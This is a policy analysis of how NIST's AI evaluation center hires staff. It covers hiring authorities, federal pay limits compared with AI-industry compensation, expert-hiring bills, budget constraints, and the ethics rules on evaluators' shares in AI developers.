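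The NIST notice for a senior cyber offense specialist, from the same month, has the opposite problem. NIST classified the job as computer science, so applicants needed a bachelor's degree either in that subject or with 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computing. A skilled hacker who left college after a year, learned to write exploits in the Air Force and holds a current TS/SCI clearance would not qualify, but might qualify for the frontier assessment job. Managers should therefore consider whom they want to hire before they accept a job classification, because direct hire does not waive its qualification requirements.

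A term appointment causes problems when it ends. An evaluator who joined in mid-2026 would have to leave by mid-2030, by which time she would know the tests, the developers and the agencies that use the results. NIST could ask OPM for an extension or select her for a new term. It could also use direct hire to give her a permanent post, but it would have to advertise the post publicly, and she would have to apply alongside everyone else. The Center can avoid some of these problems by stating the ten-year option in future announcements. I expect few evaluators to stay for ten years, but the longer limit has little downside and leaves the decision to the manager and the employee.

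Consultants pose a milder version of the same problem. They may leave with knowledge that nobody on the permanent staff has, which makes them a poor substitute for a missing team member.

### Objections based on merit and veterans' preference

Critics of direct hire worry that managers will use it to hire their friends or avoid hiring veterans. Both concerns came up when OPM proposed letting department heads approve direct hire for information technology jobs, and OPM answered them in *Examining System* (2019).

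One supporter of the proposal thought some cronyism was acceptable if it made hiring faster. OPM disagreed, calling cronyism the worst harm a government can suffer. It pointed out that the merit principles still apply to direct hires and promised to tell managers to use an objective selection process, such as taking qualified candidates in the order they find them. That method is objective but poorly suited to choosing an AI evaluator, because the first qualified applicant may be much worse than the tenth. Giving a short practical test to everyone who meets the minimum qualifications would protect merit better.

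People with experience of federal hiring raised the objections about veterans. One commenter called direct hire "often nothing more than a work around" for veterans' rights and complained that each agency would be its own judge and jury. Another, who had run an agency's examining unit, wrote that announcements open for only five days still drew 50 to 100 or more applicants for each technology job. This commenter said that managers complained because the resulting lists contained only veterans, and that the managers usually wanted to hire a contractor who already worked for them.

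OPM replied that a department head would need written evidence of a shortage and would have to notify OPM within ten business days. OPM could then demand the documents, track how many veterans the agency selected, and withdraw the authority if the agency had misused it. These are real checks, but most apply after the hiring, when a veteran who was not selected has already gone elsewhere.

NIST studied the effect on veterans during its own trial of direct hire and sent the Commerce Department a statistical analysis, but did not include the results in its public notice. When NIST extended direct hire in 2019, it promised to keep considering eligible veterans, which is a weaker commitment than giving them preference. The frontier assessment notice states that veterans' preference does not apply.

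One commenter also feared that political appointees would use ten-year term appointments to settle into the civil service. OPM agreed to review any such appointment in advance. It also dropped a plan to allow ten-year terms outside scientific and technical occupations, although it knew of no documented abuse of a similar power at the Defense Department.

The veterans' objection partly applies to the Center too. NIST's shortage finding dates from 1987 and covers whole occupations, so nobody had to show that AI evaluators in particular were scarce. They probably are, given what AI companies pay, but NIST could settle the matter by publishing how many qualified people apply for each job and how many of those it hires are veterans. The effect on veterans is also likely to differ between teams. They may do well in the cyber job without any formal preference, since many cleared hackers come from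 the military, but they have no such advantage in frontier assessment.

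## Setting pay against industry salaries

The appointment route also limits what an agency can pay. For most jobs at the Center, the highest salary NIST could offer in 2026 was $197,200. A typical software engineer at a leading AI developer can make more than twice that.

### How NIST builds an offer

A General Schedule salary is a national base rate for the job's grade and step, plus a percentage for the local labor market. OPM's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026) lists locality percentages from 17.06% to 46.34%, with San Francisco the highest and Washington at 33.94%. The lowest step of grade 13 has a base rate of about $90,925. Locality pay raises it to $121,785 in Washington (OPM, *Salary Table 2026-DCB*, 2026) and $133,060 in San Francisco (OPM, *Salary Table 2026-SF*, 2026).

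By law, base pay plus locality pay cannot exceed the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior presidential appointees. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) lists that rate as $197,200. Without the cap, the top step of grade 15 would pay about $220,000 in Washington and $240,000 in San Francisco, so employees lose more in the more expensive city.

NIST's pay bands began as an experiment that Congress ordered in 1986 and extended indefinitely in 1996, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Hiring critical technical experts* (2024). The bands keep the locality percentages and the cap. The Center usually advertises jobs at bands ZP-IV and ZP-V ("ZP" is the scientific and engineering career path). The 2026 ranges below come from the Washington and San Francisco editions of NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026).

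| Band | Equivalent grades | Washington | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZP-IV | 13 and 14 | $121,785–$187,093 | $133,060–$197,200 |
| ZP-V | 15 | $169,279–$197,200 | $184,950–$197,200 |

A broad band lets NIST start a strong candidate well above the minimum, but there is little room for raises near the top. In San Francisco, bands IV and V end at the same figure, so someone at the top of band IV gets no raise on promotion to band V. Band V there spans only $12,250, so NIST can pay a team lead with ten years' experience little more than a new one.

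The Center's vacancies show the same limits. In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200. Two months later, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) listed $121,785 to $197,200. The difference is the 1% federal raise of January 2026. Both ranges start at the Washington minimum for band IV, so the low end understates the offer for anyone applying to work in San Francisco.

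NIST used the same two pay bands for the senior cyber offense specialist, who needed a current TS/SCI clearance. The specialist's maximum pay is therefore no higher than that of a researcher who has never held a clearance.

### What AI developers pay

The median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000 a year, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief from the think tank America First Policy Institute (Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood). The brief cites Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data from employees, but links to the site's page for one company, Anthropic. The figure therefore probably describes a typical pay package at one leading developer, not the industry as a whole.

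The brief does not separate salary from equity (shares or rights to shares in the company), and Levels.fyi's totals normally combine both with bonuses. In a $500,000 package, the developer's salary alone would exceed the Center's maximum unless equity and bonuses made up more than about 61% of the total. Equity is also riskier than salary, because its value can rise or fall sharply and employees of a private company often cannot sell their shares when they want to.

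The brief also mentions extreme cases. Meta reportedly offered packages worth as much as $1.5 billion to people joining its superintelligence project, and more than 80% of staff at the chip designer Nvidia have become millionaires. Offers like Meta's go to very few people, so they are a poor guide to how much pay an evaluator gives up.

### A four-year comparison

If an engineer with a $500,000 annual package at a developer were considering the frontier assessment job, which lasts up to four years, staying at the developer would pay $2 million over that time. The table compares this with four possible federal offers, holding pay flat on both sides and leaving out taxes, pensions and other benefits.

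| Federal offer | Pay per year | Pay over four years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of band IV in Washington | $121,785 | $487,140 | $1,512,860 |
| Top of band V | $197,200 | $788,800 | $1,211,200 |
| Top of band V plus a 25% incentive each year | $246,500 | $986,000 | $1,014,000 |
| Highest rate for a critical technical expert | $292,300 | $1,169,200 | $830,800 |

The government can come closer to matching a developer's package when more of it is salary rather than equity. Suppose the package is $300,000 in salary and $200,000 in shares a year. At the top of band V, the engineer gives up about $411,000 in salary over the four years, plus $800,000 in shares. At the highest expert rate, the salary loss shrinks to about $31,000, but the loss in shares is the same. Those shares would be worth $1.6 million if they doubled in value, but if the company failed and they became worthless,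 an engineer on the highest expert rate would have lost only about $31,000 by leaving.

Federal agencies cannot offer equity, so even their best pay tools can replace only the salary in an industry offer. For an engineer who expects the company to keep growing, the shares may well matter more than the salary.

### Ways of paying more

NIST and OPM have several ways to improve an ordinary offer, each with its own limit.

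| Tool | What it provides | Main limit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Special salary rate | Higher pay for an occupation that agencies struggle to fill | $197,200 |
| Recruitment or retention incentive | Up to 25% of salary a year, or 50% with OPM's approval | Total pay of $253,100 |
| Award | Up to $10,000, or $25,000 with OPM's approval | Total pay of $253,100 |
| Student loan repayment | Up to $10,000 a year | $60,000 per person |
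| Senior-level or scientific and professional job | A separate, higher pay range | Salary of $228,000 |
| Critical position pay | A higher salary for one essential job | Normally $253,100 |
| Critical technical expert | A salary outside the normal pay rules | $292,300 |

A special salary rate has the same cap as the General Schedule. It could raise the pay of a junior evaluator in an occupation that OPM accepts has a staffing shortage, but it can't raise the pay of someone already at the $197,200 cap.

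Incentives can raise an employee's pay above that figure, up to a separate limit on total pay in a calendar year. For most employees, that limit is $253,100, the rate for level I of the Executive Schedule. Someone with a salary of $197,200 could receive a 25% incentive of $49,300, for a total of $246,500. Salvador and colleagues note that OPM can approve incentives of up to 50%, but the limit on total pay would allow this employee only another $6,600. The larger incentive is much more useful at lower salaries. It could raise the pay of an evaluator at the bottom of band IV in Washington from $121,785 to about $182,700.

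Student loan repayment is also worth most to people early in their careers. An agency can pay $10,000 a year toward federal loans if the employee agrees to stay for at least three years, so a recruit on a four-year term could receive up to $40,000. That might sway a recent PhD graduate with debts, but not an engineer who would have to give up $200,000 a year in shares.

The government also has a separate pay range for a small number of senior specialists outside management. OPM sets the maximum at $228,000 if the agency has a certified appraisal system and $209,600 if it does not. These employees receive no locality pay, but under a certified system their total pay, including awards, can reach the Vice President's official salary of $292,300. Such a job could suit a team's chief scientist, but OPM controls how many each agency has.

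Critical position pay also depends on OPM, which can authorize a higher salary for a job that requires exceptional expertise and is critical to the agency's mission. Salvador and colleagues want OPM to extend it to some AI jobs. The higher pay would help with a few hires, but an agency has to justify each job separately, which is slow for a unit with about 20 staff.

### The 15 places for critical technical experts

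NIST's strongest tool is section 275(b) of title 15 of the US Code, which lets it appoint scientific, engineering and professional staff without regard to the usual laws on appointment, classification and pay. NIST can pay them up to the rate set under section 104 of title 3, which is the Vice President's salary. It would not need to combine a pay band, an incentive and an award to make one of these experts an offer.

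The law allows no more than 15 such appointments across all of NIST, not just the Center, so an AI evaluator may have to compete for one with specialists in quantum computing or semiconductors. The authority expires on August 9, 2027, five years after Congress created it in the CHIPS and Science Act.

NIST does not appear to publish how many of the 15 places it has filled. The nearest public evidence is from March 2025, when NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees. It had hired 42 of them under provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act, according to Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025). Section 275(b) of the act covers only 15 people, so at most 15 of the 42 were critical technical experts, and possibly none were.

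If NIST did dismiss some of its experts, it may not be able to fill their places again. The law says that the Director "shall appoint not more than 15 personnel," without specifying whether the limit is 15 at a time or 15 in total.

The expiry date also makes offers harder to explain, because the law does not state whether an expert appointed before August 2027 would keep the higher salary afterward. A candidate who received such an offer in spring 2027 could reasonably ask for a written answer before giving up a job in industry.

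### Whether a pay freeze lowers the ceiling

The Vice President's official salary for 2026 is $292,300, but Congress has long frozen the pay of senior political officials, so the Vice President's actual pay at the start of the year was $235,100. Section 275(b) refers to the highest compensation "payable" at the Vice President's rate, which could mean the lower figure. The difference for an expert would be $57,200 a year.

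*Updated Guidance* (Hinton, 2025), an OPM memo to agencies, supports using the higher figure. The freeze covers political appointees, and official rates still set everyone else's pay limits. The memo does not mention section 275(b), but its rule is general, so NIST should be able to pay a nonpolitical expert up to $292,300. A political appointee hired under the same section would probably face the frozen limit.

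That memo applied only through January 30, 2026, and left any extension to Congress. If the freeze ended, the Vice President's actual pay would rise to the official rate, which would remove the ambiguity. The usable ceiling for a nonpolitical expert is $292,300 in either case.

Government Executive's *Trump formally proposes pay freeze for most federal workers* (2026) reports President Trump's plan to freeze most federal salaries in 2027. The freeze would probably hold these ceilings at their 2026 levels while prices rose. At the article's inflation rate of 3.3%, a salary of $197,200 would lose about $6,300 in purchasing power in a year.

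Trump told Congress in August that the freeze would not harm recruitment. In the same letter, he gave federal law enforcement officers a 3.8% raise to improve recruitment and retention. Congress can override the freeze even after the year has begun. In early 2019, it gave federal workers an average raise of 1.9%, backdated to the start of the year.

### The expert-hiring bills of 2026

Several proposals in Congress would allow more hiring at these higher rates. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3952, would raise NIST's limit from 15 experts to 30 and extend the authority to December 30, 2035. The limit would still apply to NIST as a whole. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the bill in February with one other Republican and two Democrats.

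H.R. 9363 would give the Center 15 positions of its own, with the same pay ceiling, and leave NIST's existing authority unchanged. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) also authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. But the new section of law, including the hiring authority, would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the hiring authority would expire in December 2031, about nine months before the last year of authorized funding ends.

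The remaining proposal concerns the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of sensitive technology. H.R. 7003 would let the bureau hire 25 experts. Representative Jefferson Shreve of Indiana proposed a detailed plan for the same number in June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). His plan would allow salaries up to the senior-level maximum plus locality pay, and limit total compensation to the Vice President's. Experts could serve for five years, with a possible sixth.

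| Proposal | Expert places | Employer | End of the authority | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 | 30, including the existing 15 | All of NIST | December 30, 2035 | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in February 2026 |
| H.R. 9363 | 15 | The Center | Five years after enactment | Cleared the House Science Committee in June 2026 |
| H.R. 7003 and the Shreve amendment | 25 | The export-control bureau | Five years after enactment, under the amendment | Amendment offered in June 2026 |

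Shreve's amendment deals with two questions that section 275(b) leaves open. It limits the number of experts "at any time," so a departure would free a place. It also protects the appointments and salaries of existing experts if the head of the bureau ends the program early. Congress could easily add both provisions to the NIST bills.

H.R. 9363 is the most useful of these bills for the Center, because the Center's evaluators would not have to compete with the rest of NIST for a place. S. 3952 would be better for a candidate who wants assurance that the authority will still exist in five years. The export-control proposal would not help the Center directly, and it could create a competitor for staff within the same department, since the bureau could offer more than NIST's normal pay bands.

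Salvador and colleagues propose something broader, a program for "Highly Qualified AI Experts" modeled on one at the Pentagon. Agency heads or chief AI officers could each hire up to 20 people outside the normal hiring and pay rules. Evaluators could then get similar pay at many agencies, so the Center would have to compete more on the work itself.

### What a $10 million budget can buy

The Center has permission to pay salaries of $292,300, but its budget limits how many it can fund. The calculation below uses the $10 million Congress gave the Center for fiscal 2026. It assumes that half goes to pay and benefits, and that benefits add 35% to each salary. The other half has to cover computing, contracts, equipment and other costs.

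| Salary for every employee | Cost with benefits | Employees that $5 million supports |
|---|---|---|
| $160,000, near the middle of band IV | $216,000 | 23 |
| $197,200, the top of band V | $266,220 | 18 |
| $292,300, the top expert rate | $394,605 | 12 |

The assumed staff share is deliberately generous, since only about a third of the increase NIST requested for 2027 would go to staff. Some evaluation work also has large costs besides salaries, such as running a large model thousands of times.

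Under two NIST budget requests, which cover different work, most of the money sought for each position would have gone to things other than salary. The 2027 request sought about $470,000 for each new position at the Center. For fiscal 2025, NIST (2024) asked for $47.7 million and 44 positions for research, testing and standards in AI, or almost $1.1 million per position. At the 2025 rate, $10 million would support only nine people.

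Fifteen experts at the highest rate would cost about $5.9 million with benefits. That is more than the staff budget in this example, so the Center could not fill all 15 places under H.R. 9363 without the bill's funding or cuts to other work. With a $20 million budget, again half for staff, it could pay for the 15 experts and still employ 18 people at $160,000.

A more realistic plan would pay the top rate to a few people. Raising five evaluators from $197,200 to $292,300 would cost about $640,000 a year with benefits, roughly the cost of three more evaluators at $160,000 each. The raises could be worthwhile if those five can design tests that nobody else on the staff could, but not if the Center's main problem is having too few people to run the tests and read the logs.

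### Whether pay is the main barrier

Pay is probably the largest single barrier to the government hiring AI experts from leading developers. But the shortfall of $1.2 million over four years applies only to people who have, or could get, a $500,000 package. A postdoctoral researcher or an evaluator at a nonprofit may well find $150,000 attractive.

Salvador and colleagues treat pay as one of three barriers, alongside slow hiring and an unattractive workplace. They also mention that recruits may have to sell shares in technology companies. Their evidence on the workplace is weaker than their evidence on pay. They cite a 1955 article for the claim that people have long seen government careers as lacking prestige. In 2018, government technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one, which could reflect low prestige, but also low starting pay or slow hiring.

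The government can attract a lot of interest without matching industry pay. The US Tech Force, a federal program that recruits technologists for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to the same brief. The program planned cohorts of 1,000, so about 35 people expressed interest for every place. However, they did not commit to accepting a federal salary, and the total does not show how many of them could evaluate an advanced model.

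Salvador and colleagues argue that many top AI researchers choose employers for their mission and startup atmosphere. If so, the Center can compete partly on its work. But AI companies also recruit people who want to make AI safer, and offer them more money, so the government's mission does not automatically give it an advantage.

Access to developers' models before release is a more distinctive advantage. A developer's safety researcher usually has deeper access to that company's models but seldom has access to a competitor's unreleased ones. An evaluator at the Center may be able to compare unreleased models from several developers and explain the results to officials who make national security decisions, a combination few private jobs offer.

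The Center's San Francisco office probably makes location less of a barrier to hiring. Engineers in the city can join without moving, and those who work in person there are close to several of the main developers. But the salary cap partly cancels this advantage. Locality pay is supposed to reflect San Francisco's higher wages, yet senior staff there receive the same $197,200 as their colleagues in Washington.

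Some recruits may also expect to earn the money back later. Four years of testing models from rival companies and briefing officials could lead to a better job in industry, policy or research. But to recover the $1.2 million, the engineer in the earlier example would need about $120,000 a year in extra pay for the next ten years, or more if the shares grew in value, and few people could rely on that. Someone starting from a $150,000 job at a nonprofit has no such loss to recover, and the experience could be a good investment.

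The best evidence would come from people who turned the Center down. NIST could record why each candidate declined an offer or withdrew, what salary and equity the competing employer offered, and whether a larger offer would have changed the decision. Even 20 or 30 cases would help show whether the Center should spend its next dollar on higher salaries or on more posts. The immediate constraint in autumn 2026 was a lack of vacancies. None of the Center's six teams was hiring, even for candidates willing to work for $121,785.

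## Handling financial and personal ties to AI developers

AI developers pay their staff much of their compensation in shares, so many of the strongest candidates for the Center own stock in a company whose models they would test. These evaluators could gain or lose money depending on the test results. AI evaluators follow the same federal ethics rules as federal drug reviewers and the engineers who test military aircraft, with no special rules of their own.

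### The disclosure form

A recruit to the frontier assessment team must file Office of Government Ethics (OGE) Form 450 within 30 days of starting and every year after that, according to NIST. Employees use the form to list their investments, outside positions and continuing arrangements with past employers, and agency ethics officials review it in confidence. A critical technical expert on the top salary would probably have to file a longer, public report, because that salary is well above the threshold for public filing.

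Evaluators have 30 days to file the financial disclosure form, but the criminal ban on conflicts of interest applies from their first day. An evaluator could therefore break the law before anyone has read the form. NIST can prevent this by asking candidates about their family's investments as soon as they accept the tentative offer.

### The criminal ban on conflicts of interest

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The ban applies only if they take part "personally and substantially," but giving advice can be enough. The maximum penalty is one year in prison, or five years for a willful violation. Prosecutions are rare. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from TRAC, a research group that compiles federal enforcement data, listed two for fiscal 2026 as of August.

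Under the Code of Federal Regulations, active supervision counts as taking part, so a team lead with shares in a developer could not hand the test to a junior colleague and then direct the work. The restriction applies only if the matter has a "direct and predictable" effect on the employee's finances, which the regulations define as a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss of any amount.

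A spouse's or minor child's investments count as the employee's own. So do the financial interests of an organization the employee serves as a director or trustee, and of a company the employee is negotiating with for a job. An unmarried partner's shares do not trigger the criminal ban, but a separate impartiality rule covers them.

Section 208 allows some financial ties to a developer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) gives the example of an Environmental Protection Agency engineer who is due a fixed pension of $500 a month from a waste company. The engineer may inspect the company without violating section 208, because the inspections are unlikely to affect its ability to pay the pension. A fixed bonus that a large developer still owes a former employee would probably be similar, but the value of the developer's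 shares depends on how well its models do.

### When testing a model is a particular matter

Section 208 applies only to a "particular matter," meaning one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small and identifiable class of them. For example, the term covers a safety rule for meat-packing plants but not one for every employer in the country. NIST does not appear to publish how it classifies the Center's work, so the table applies the general definitions.

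| Work at the Center | Likely classification | Who may have to stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Studying how to score partly finished tasks | Not a particular matter | Nobody |
| Writing advice for all organizations that use AI | Not a particular matter | Nobody |
| Writing guidelines aimed at a few leading developers | Particular matter without specific parties | Owners of shares in any of those developers |
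| Testing an unreleased model under an agreement with its developer | Particular matter with specific parties | Owners of shares in that developer, and perhaps in its rivals |
| Comparing two companies' models on ability and cost | Particular matter with specific parties | Owners of shares in either company |

A test by the Center may have a direct effect on a developer, even though nobody has to act on the result. The developer may delay a release after a bad result, and a published assessment can influence customers. The Center publishes assessments of named companies' models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which NIST lists on the Center's main page. A test reported only in an internal memo that few people read plausibly has no direct effect.

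The closest comparison is in the impartiality rule, whose examples include Defense Department employees who test a contractor's avionics and jet engines. The rule treats both tests as matters with specific parties. The comparison is imperfect because the Defense Department may buy the engine, while the Center does not buy the models it tests. But since a mistake could be a crime, an evaluator with shares in the developer should assume that the ban applies.

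### Shares in a rival developer

Owning shares in one company does not automatically bar an employee from work on its competitors. In one example in the Code of Federal Regulations, an employee of the National Library of Medicine and a spouse own most of a computer company. Their company does not bid for a library contract, but a competitor does. The employee may help judge the bids, because any effect on the couple's company would be indirect and speculative.

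In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, an advisory committee is reviewing a new lung cancer drug, and one member owns $20,000 of stock in the company that makes the only similar drug on the market. Approval of the new drug would take sales from that company, so the member has a financial interest in the decision. The member may take part only because the holding is small enough for an exemption.

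The market for the most advanced AI models is probably closer to the drug example, since a handful of companies compete for many of the same customers. If the Center found that one developer's new model was better and cheaper than the others, rival developers could lose business. Similarly, someone with shares in an American developer might benefit if the Center gave a cheap Chinese model a poor assessment.

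Under the regulation, an employee's shares in a company can also create a conflict in a matter that involves the company's parent, subsidiary or affiliate. Google has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so an ethics official may need to consider an employee's Google shares when assigning a test of an Anthropic model.

### Former employers and personal relationships

Selling the shares does not remove every conflict of interest. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025) covers cases in which a reasonable person who knew the facts would question an employee's impartiality. For one year after resigning from a company, an evaluator normally has to stay out of matters that involve it. The rule applies only to matters with specific parties, so a former OpenAI researcher could help write general guidelines in their first week on the job.

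An evaluator also has a "covered relationship" with the employer of a spouse, parent or child. The rule extends to the finances of anyone in the household, which could easily matter at the Center's San Francisco office. An evaluator whose roommate owns shares in a developer should ask an ethics official before testing that developer's model. Friendships can count too. In one example, a Defense Department employee leads the testing of a jet engine, and the employee's lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it.

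The agency can authorize the evaluator to take part if the government's need outweighs the doubts about impartiality. Officials consider how much discretion the employee would have, how sensitive the matter is and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. They must not consider the employee's reputation for honesty. In another example, a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recently worked at a brokerage that the SEC is investigating for insider trading. The SEC may be unable to justify letting that person join the investigation, but it might let them review one of the brokerage's routine filings.

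By the same logic, the Center could let a former employee of a developer run a standard benchmark on the developer's new model, while someone else decides whether the model is dangerous. This authorization applies only to the impartiality rule and cannot override section 208 if the evaluator still owns shares.

### Payments and gifts from developers

A payment from a developer to a departing employee can extend the employee's recusal period in a later government job. Under section 2635.503 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an employee who has received a "covered payment" from a former employer must stay out of matters involving that employer for two years from the date of the payment. The payment must exceed $10,000, and the employer must have decided on it after learning that the employee might take a government job. Before 2024 the regulation called these "extraordinary payments."

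A payment does not start the two-year period if it is made under a qualifying program, such as a written severance plan whose terms are no better for people who join the government than for other leavers. Suppose a developer gives a departing engineer $200,000 of shares that would otherwise have expired. The shares do not start the period if every employee with five years' service is entitled to the same treatment under the developer's written plan, but they do if the board makes an exception because the engineer is going to the Center. The head of the agency, or an official with delegated authority, can waive the restriction in writing if the payment was too small to raise reasonable doubts.

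A developer also cannot make up the difference in pay. Section 209 of the same title of the U.S. Code forbids anyone except the government from paying an employee for government work. If a developer paid $302,800 a year to raise a $197,200 federal salary to $500,000, both the company and the evaluator would commit a crime. The employee may stay in a former employer's genuine pension, profit-sharing or stock bonus plan, but a continuing right to receive the developer's shares would give the evaluator a financial interest under section 208.

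Section 209 does not cover unpaid employees or special government employees, who serve for up to 130 days a year. Some staff on loan from other institutions have different conflict-of-interest rules.

Small gifts have a separate limit of $20. The Office of Government Ethics' *Modernization Updates to Standards of Ethical Conduct* (2024) kept that limit, although two individuals and a federal agency had asked in 2023 for it to be raised because of inflation. An evaluator can accept a sandwich during a meeting at a developer's office, but not a free personal subscription worth $200 a month, unless another exception applies.

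### Leaving for a developer

Evaluators can work for a developer as soon as they leave the government, even if they tested its models. Section 207 of title 18 mainly limits their contact with the government on the company's behalf. The Code of Federal Regulations lists a permanent restriction for particular matters the person worked on and a two-year restriction for those under the person's official responsibility. An evaluator who tested a model could join its developer and help improve the model, but could never try to persuade NIST to change that test's result.

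Section 207 bars former senior employees from representing anyone before their old agency for a year, even on matters they never handled. The pay threshold for counting as senior is 86.5% of level II of the Executive Schedule, which was about $197,220 in 2026. The cap for the Center's normal pay bands was $20 lower. A critical technical expert with a salary of $292,300 would be over the threshold, so the Center's best-paid recruits would face the tightest limits after leaving.

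An evaluator who sends a resume to an AI developer must normally stop working on matters that would directly affect that company, even before negotiations begin. Employees who file public financial reports must disclose job negotiations within three business days. Those who file confidentially need not tell anyone unless they have to arrange a recusal, so a manager may learn that someone is job hunting only when that person withdraws from a test.

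### An engineer with $3 million in private shares

Suppose an engineer resigns from a developer on February 1, 2027, and joins the Center on March 1 for a four-year term. She owns $3 million of vested shares, which she can keep after leaving, and the company is not listed on a stock exchange. The Center wants her to test models from five developers, including her old employer.

She could keep the shares and recuse herself. If her team runs ten evaluations a year, two for each developer, she would have to miss at least the two on her old employer's models. If four of the others include a direct comparison with those models, she would miss six. She would miss all ten if ethics officials decided that every test of a rival could affect the value of her shares.

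A waiver would let her keep the shares and do the work. Before she took part, the official who appointed her would have to decide in writing that her interest was not substantial enough to affect her integrity. Officials consider the value of the holding and its share of the person's total assets. If a test changed the developer's value by 1%, she would gain or lose $30,000, almost two months' pay at $197,200 a year, so a full waiver looks very hard to justify. A narrower waiver might cover work on general guidelines, which would have less effect on any one company.

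Officials may also weigh how much they need the employee, but a $3 million interest is still substantial even when experts are scarce. The law is more flexible for advisory committees, where the need for a member's services can outweigh the conflict. The public can request copies of either kind of waiver, although the agency may withhold some details.

The remaining choice is divestiture, which the Center could require because recusal would keep her from work central to her job. In an Air Force example from the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency can require a candidate to sell $33,778 of stock in an engine manufacturer as a condition of a promotion. An employee normally has at most 90 days to sell after receiving the instruction.

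If the shares cost her $300,000, a sale would produce a taxable gain of $2.7 million. At a combined federal rate of 23.8%, the tax would be about $643,000, before any state tax. Section 1043 of the tax code lets her postpone the tax if she gets a certificate of divestiture from OGE before selling and puts the proceeds into US government securities or diversified funds within 60 days of the sale. If she reinvested only $2.5 million, she would owe tax now on $500,000 of the gain, or about $119,000.

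An employee who sells before getting the certificate loses the tax deferral. A recruit who sold everything before her first day to avoid trouble could face an immediate tax bill of about $643,000. Even with the certificate, she would only delay the tax, because her new investments would carry over the low original cost of her shares and she would owe the tax when she sold them.

The table compares her choices, assuming that the company made no covered payment when she left.

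| Choice | Old employer's models | Rivals' models | Federal tax now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shares | Off limits while she owns them | Some or all off limits | None |
| Sell without a certificate | Off limits until February 2028, unless the agency authorizes the work | Open after the sale | About $643,000 |
| Sell with a certificate and reinvest everything | Off limits until February 2028, unless the agency authorizes the work | Open after the sale | None |

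If she sold by the end of May 2027, she could test rivals' models for 45 of her 48 months at the Center, and her old employer's for 37. A covered payment dated February 1, 2027, would reduce the 37 months to 25.

Tax may not be her main objection to selling. If the developer's shares doubled over the four years, the shares she sold would have been worth $6 million. The same $3 million in a diversified fund growing by 7% a year would reach about $3.9 million. The difference of almost $2.1 million is more than two and a half times her total federal salary of $788,800. But the developer's shares could also collapse, and then the forced sale would have saved her money.

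She may not be able to sell quickly, because some private companies let employees sell only when the company arranges it. The agency must consider how easy the asset is to sell and can allow more than 90 days for unusual hardship, but she remains recused until she sells. If the next opportunity were a year away, she would be recused from at least part of the work for a quarter of her term. Selling to a private buyer at a 20% discount would cost her $600,000.

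Unvested shares are usually simpler, since employees normally lose them when they resign. If the developer lets an employee keep a right to receive them later, that right is a financial interest even before she owns the shares. An option to buy shares is also a financial interest.

### Small holdings and stock-market listings

Employees can keep small amounts of stock in listed companies. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the main limit from $5,000 to $15,000. The table gives the limits in the 2009 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, which apply to the combined holdings of the employee, spouse and minor children.

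| Situation | Most stock the family can own |
|---|---|
| A matter with specific parties, such as a test of one developer's model | $15,000 |
| The same kind of matter, when the family owns stock only in affected companies that are not parties, such as a rival | $25,000 |
| A particular matter without specific parties, such as guidelines for leading developers | $25,000 in one company and $50,000 in all affected companies |

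Evaluators can hold any amount in diversified mutual funds, so someone with $500,000 in a broad fund that holds Google and Microsoft can test both companies' models. For funds that specialize in an affected industry, such as technology, the limit is $50,000 in total.

The small-stock exemptions don't cover private companies. An evaluator with $12,000 of Microsoft stock can test a Microsoft model, but one with $12,000 of shares in a private developer needs a waiver to test that developer's model.

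Fortune reported that Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. People who own its shares cannot use the exemptions until the stock is publicly traded, which under the ethics rules means that the company has registered it with the SEC and an exchange has listed it. After that, an evaluator with $12,000 of Anthropic stock could test its models without a waiver.

A listing would mainly make it easier for the engineer with $3 million to sell. Her holding would still be 200 times the $15,000 limit, though she could keep a small part of it. New listings often come with a lock-up of up to about six months, during which employees cannot sell, and this could outlast the normal 90 days for divestiture. The exemptions cover common and preferred stock but do not mention options, so an evaluator with options might still need a waiver after the listing.

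### The debate about recruiting from developers

People who have recently worked at a developer know how its models behave, where its tests are weak and what its staff worry about. The impartiality rule keeps them away from that company's models for the first year. Leading models change every few months, so much of this knowledge may be out of date by the time they can use it.

The loss is limited because an engineer who has sold her shares can test rivals' models immediately, and skills such as building agent tests or spotting a model that cheats are useful on any company's system. The problem is worse for a small unit like the Center, where the person who has to stay out may be the only one who understands a certain kind of test. When her work is hard to reassign, the agency has a reason to authorize her to take part under the impartiality rule and, if she still owns the shares, to order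 her to sell them.

The Center and its predecessor have both sought senior staff from AI developers. Paul Christiano, who led a research team at OpenAI, became the predecessor institute's head of AI safety in 2024. To take the job, he gave up his seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. In 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI, as the Center's director but replaced him during onboarding, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

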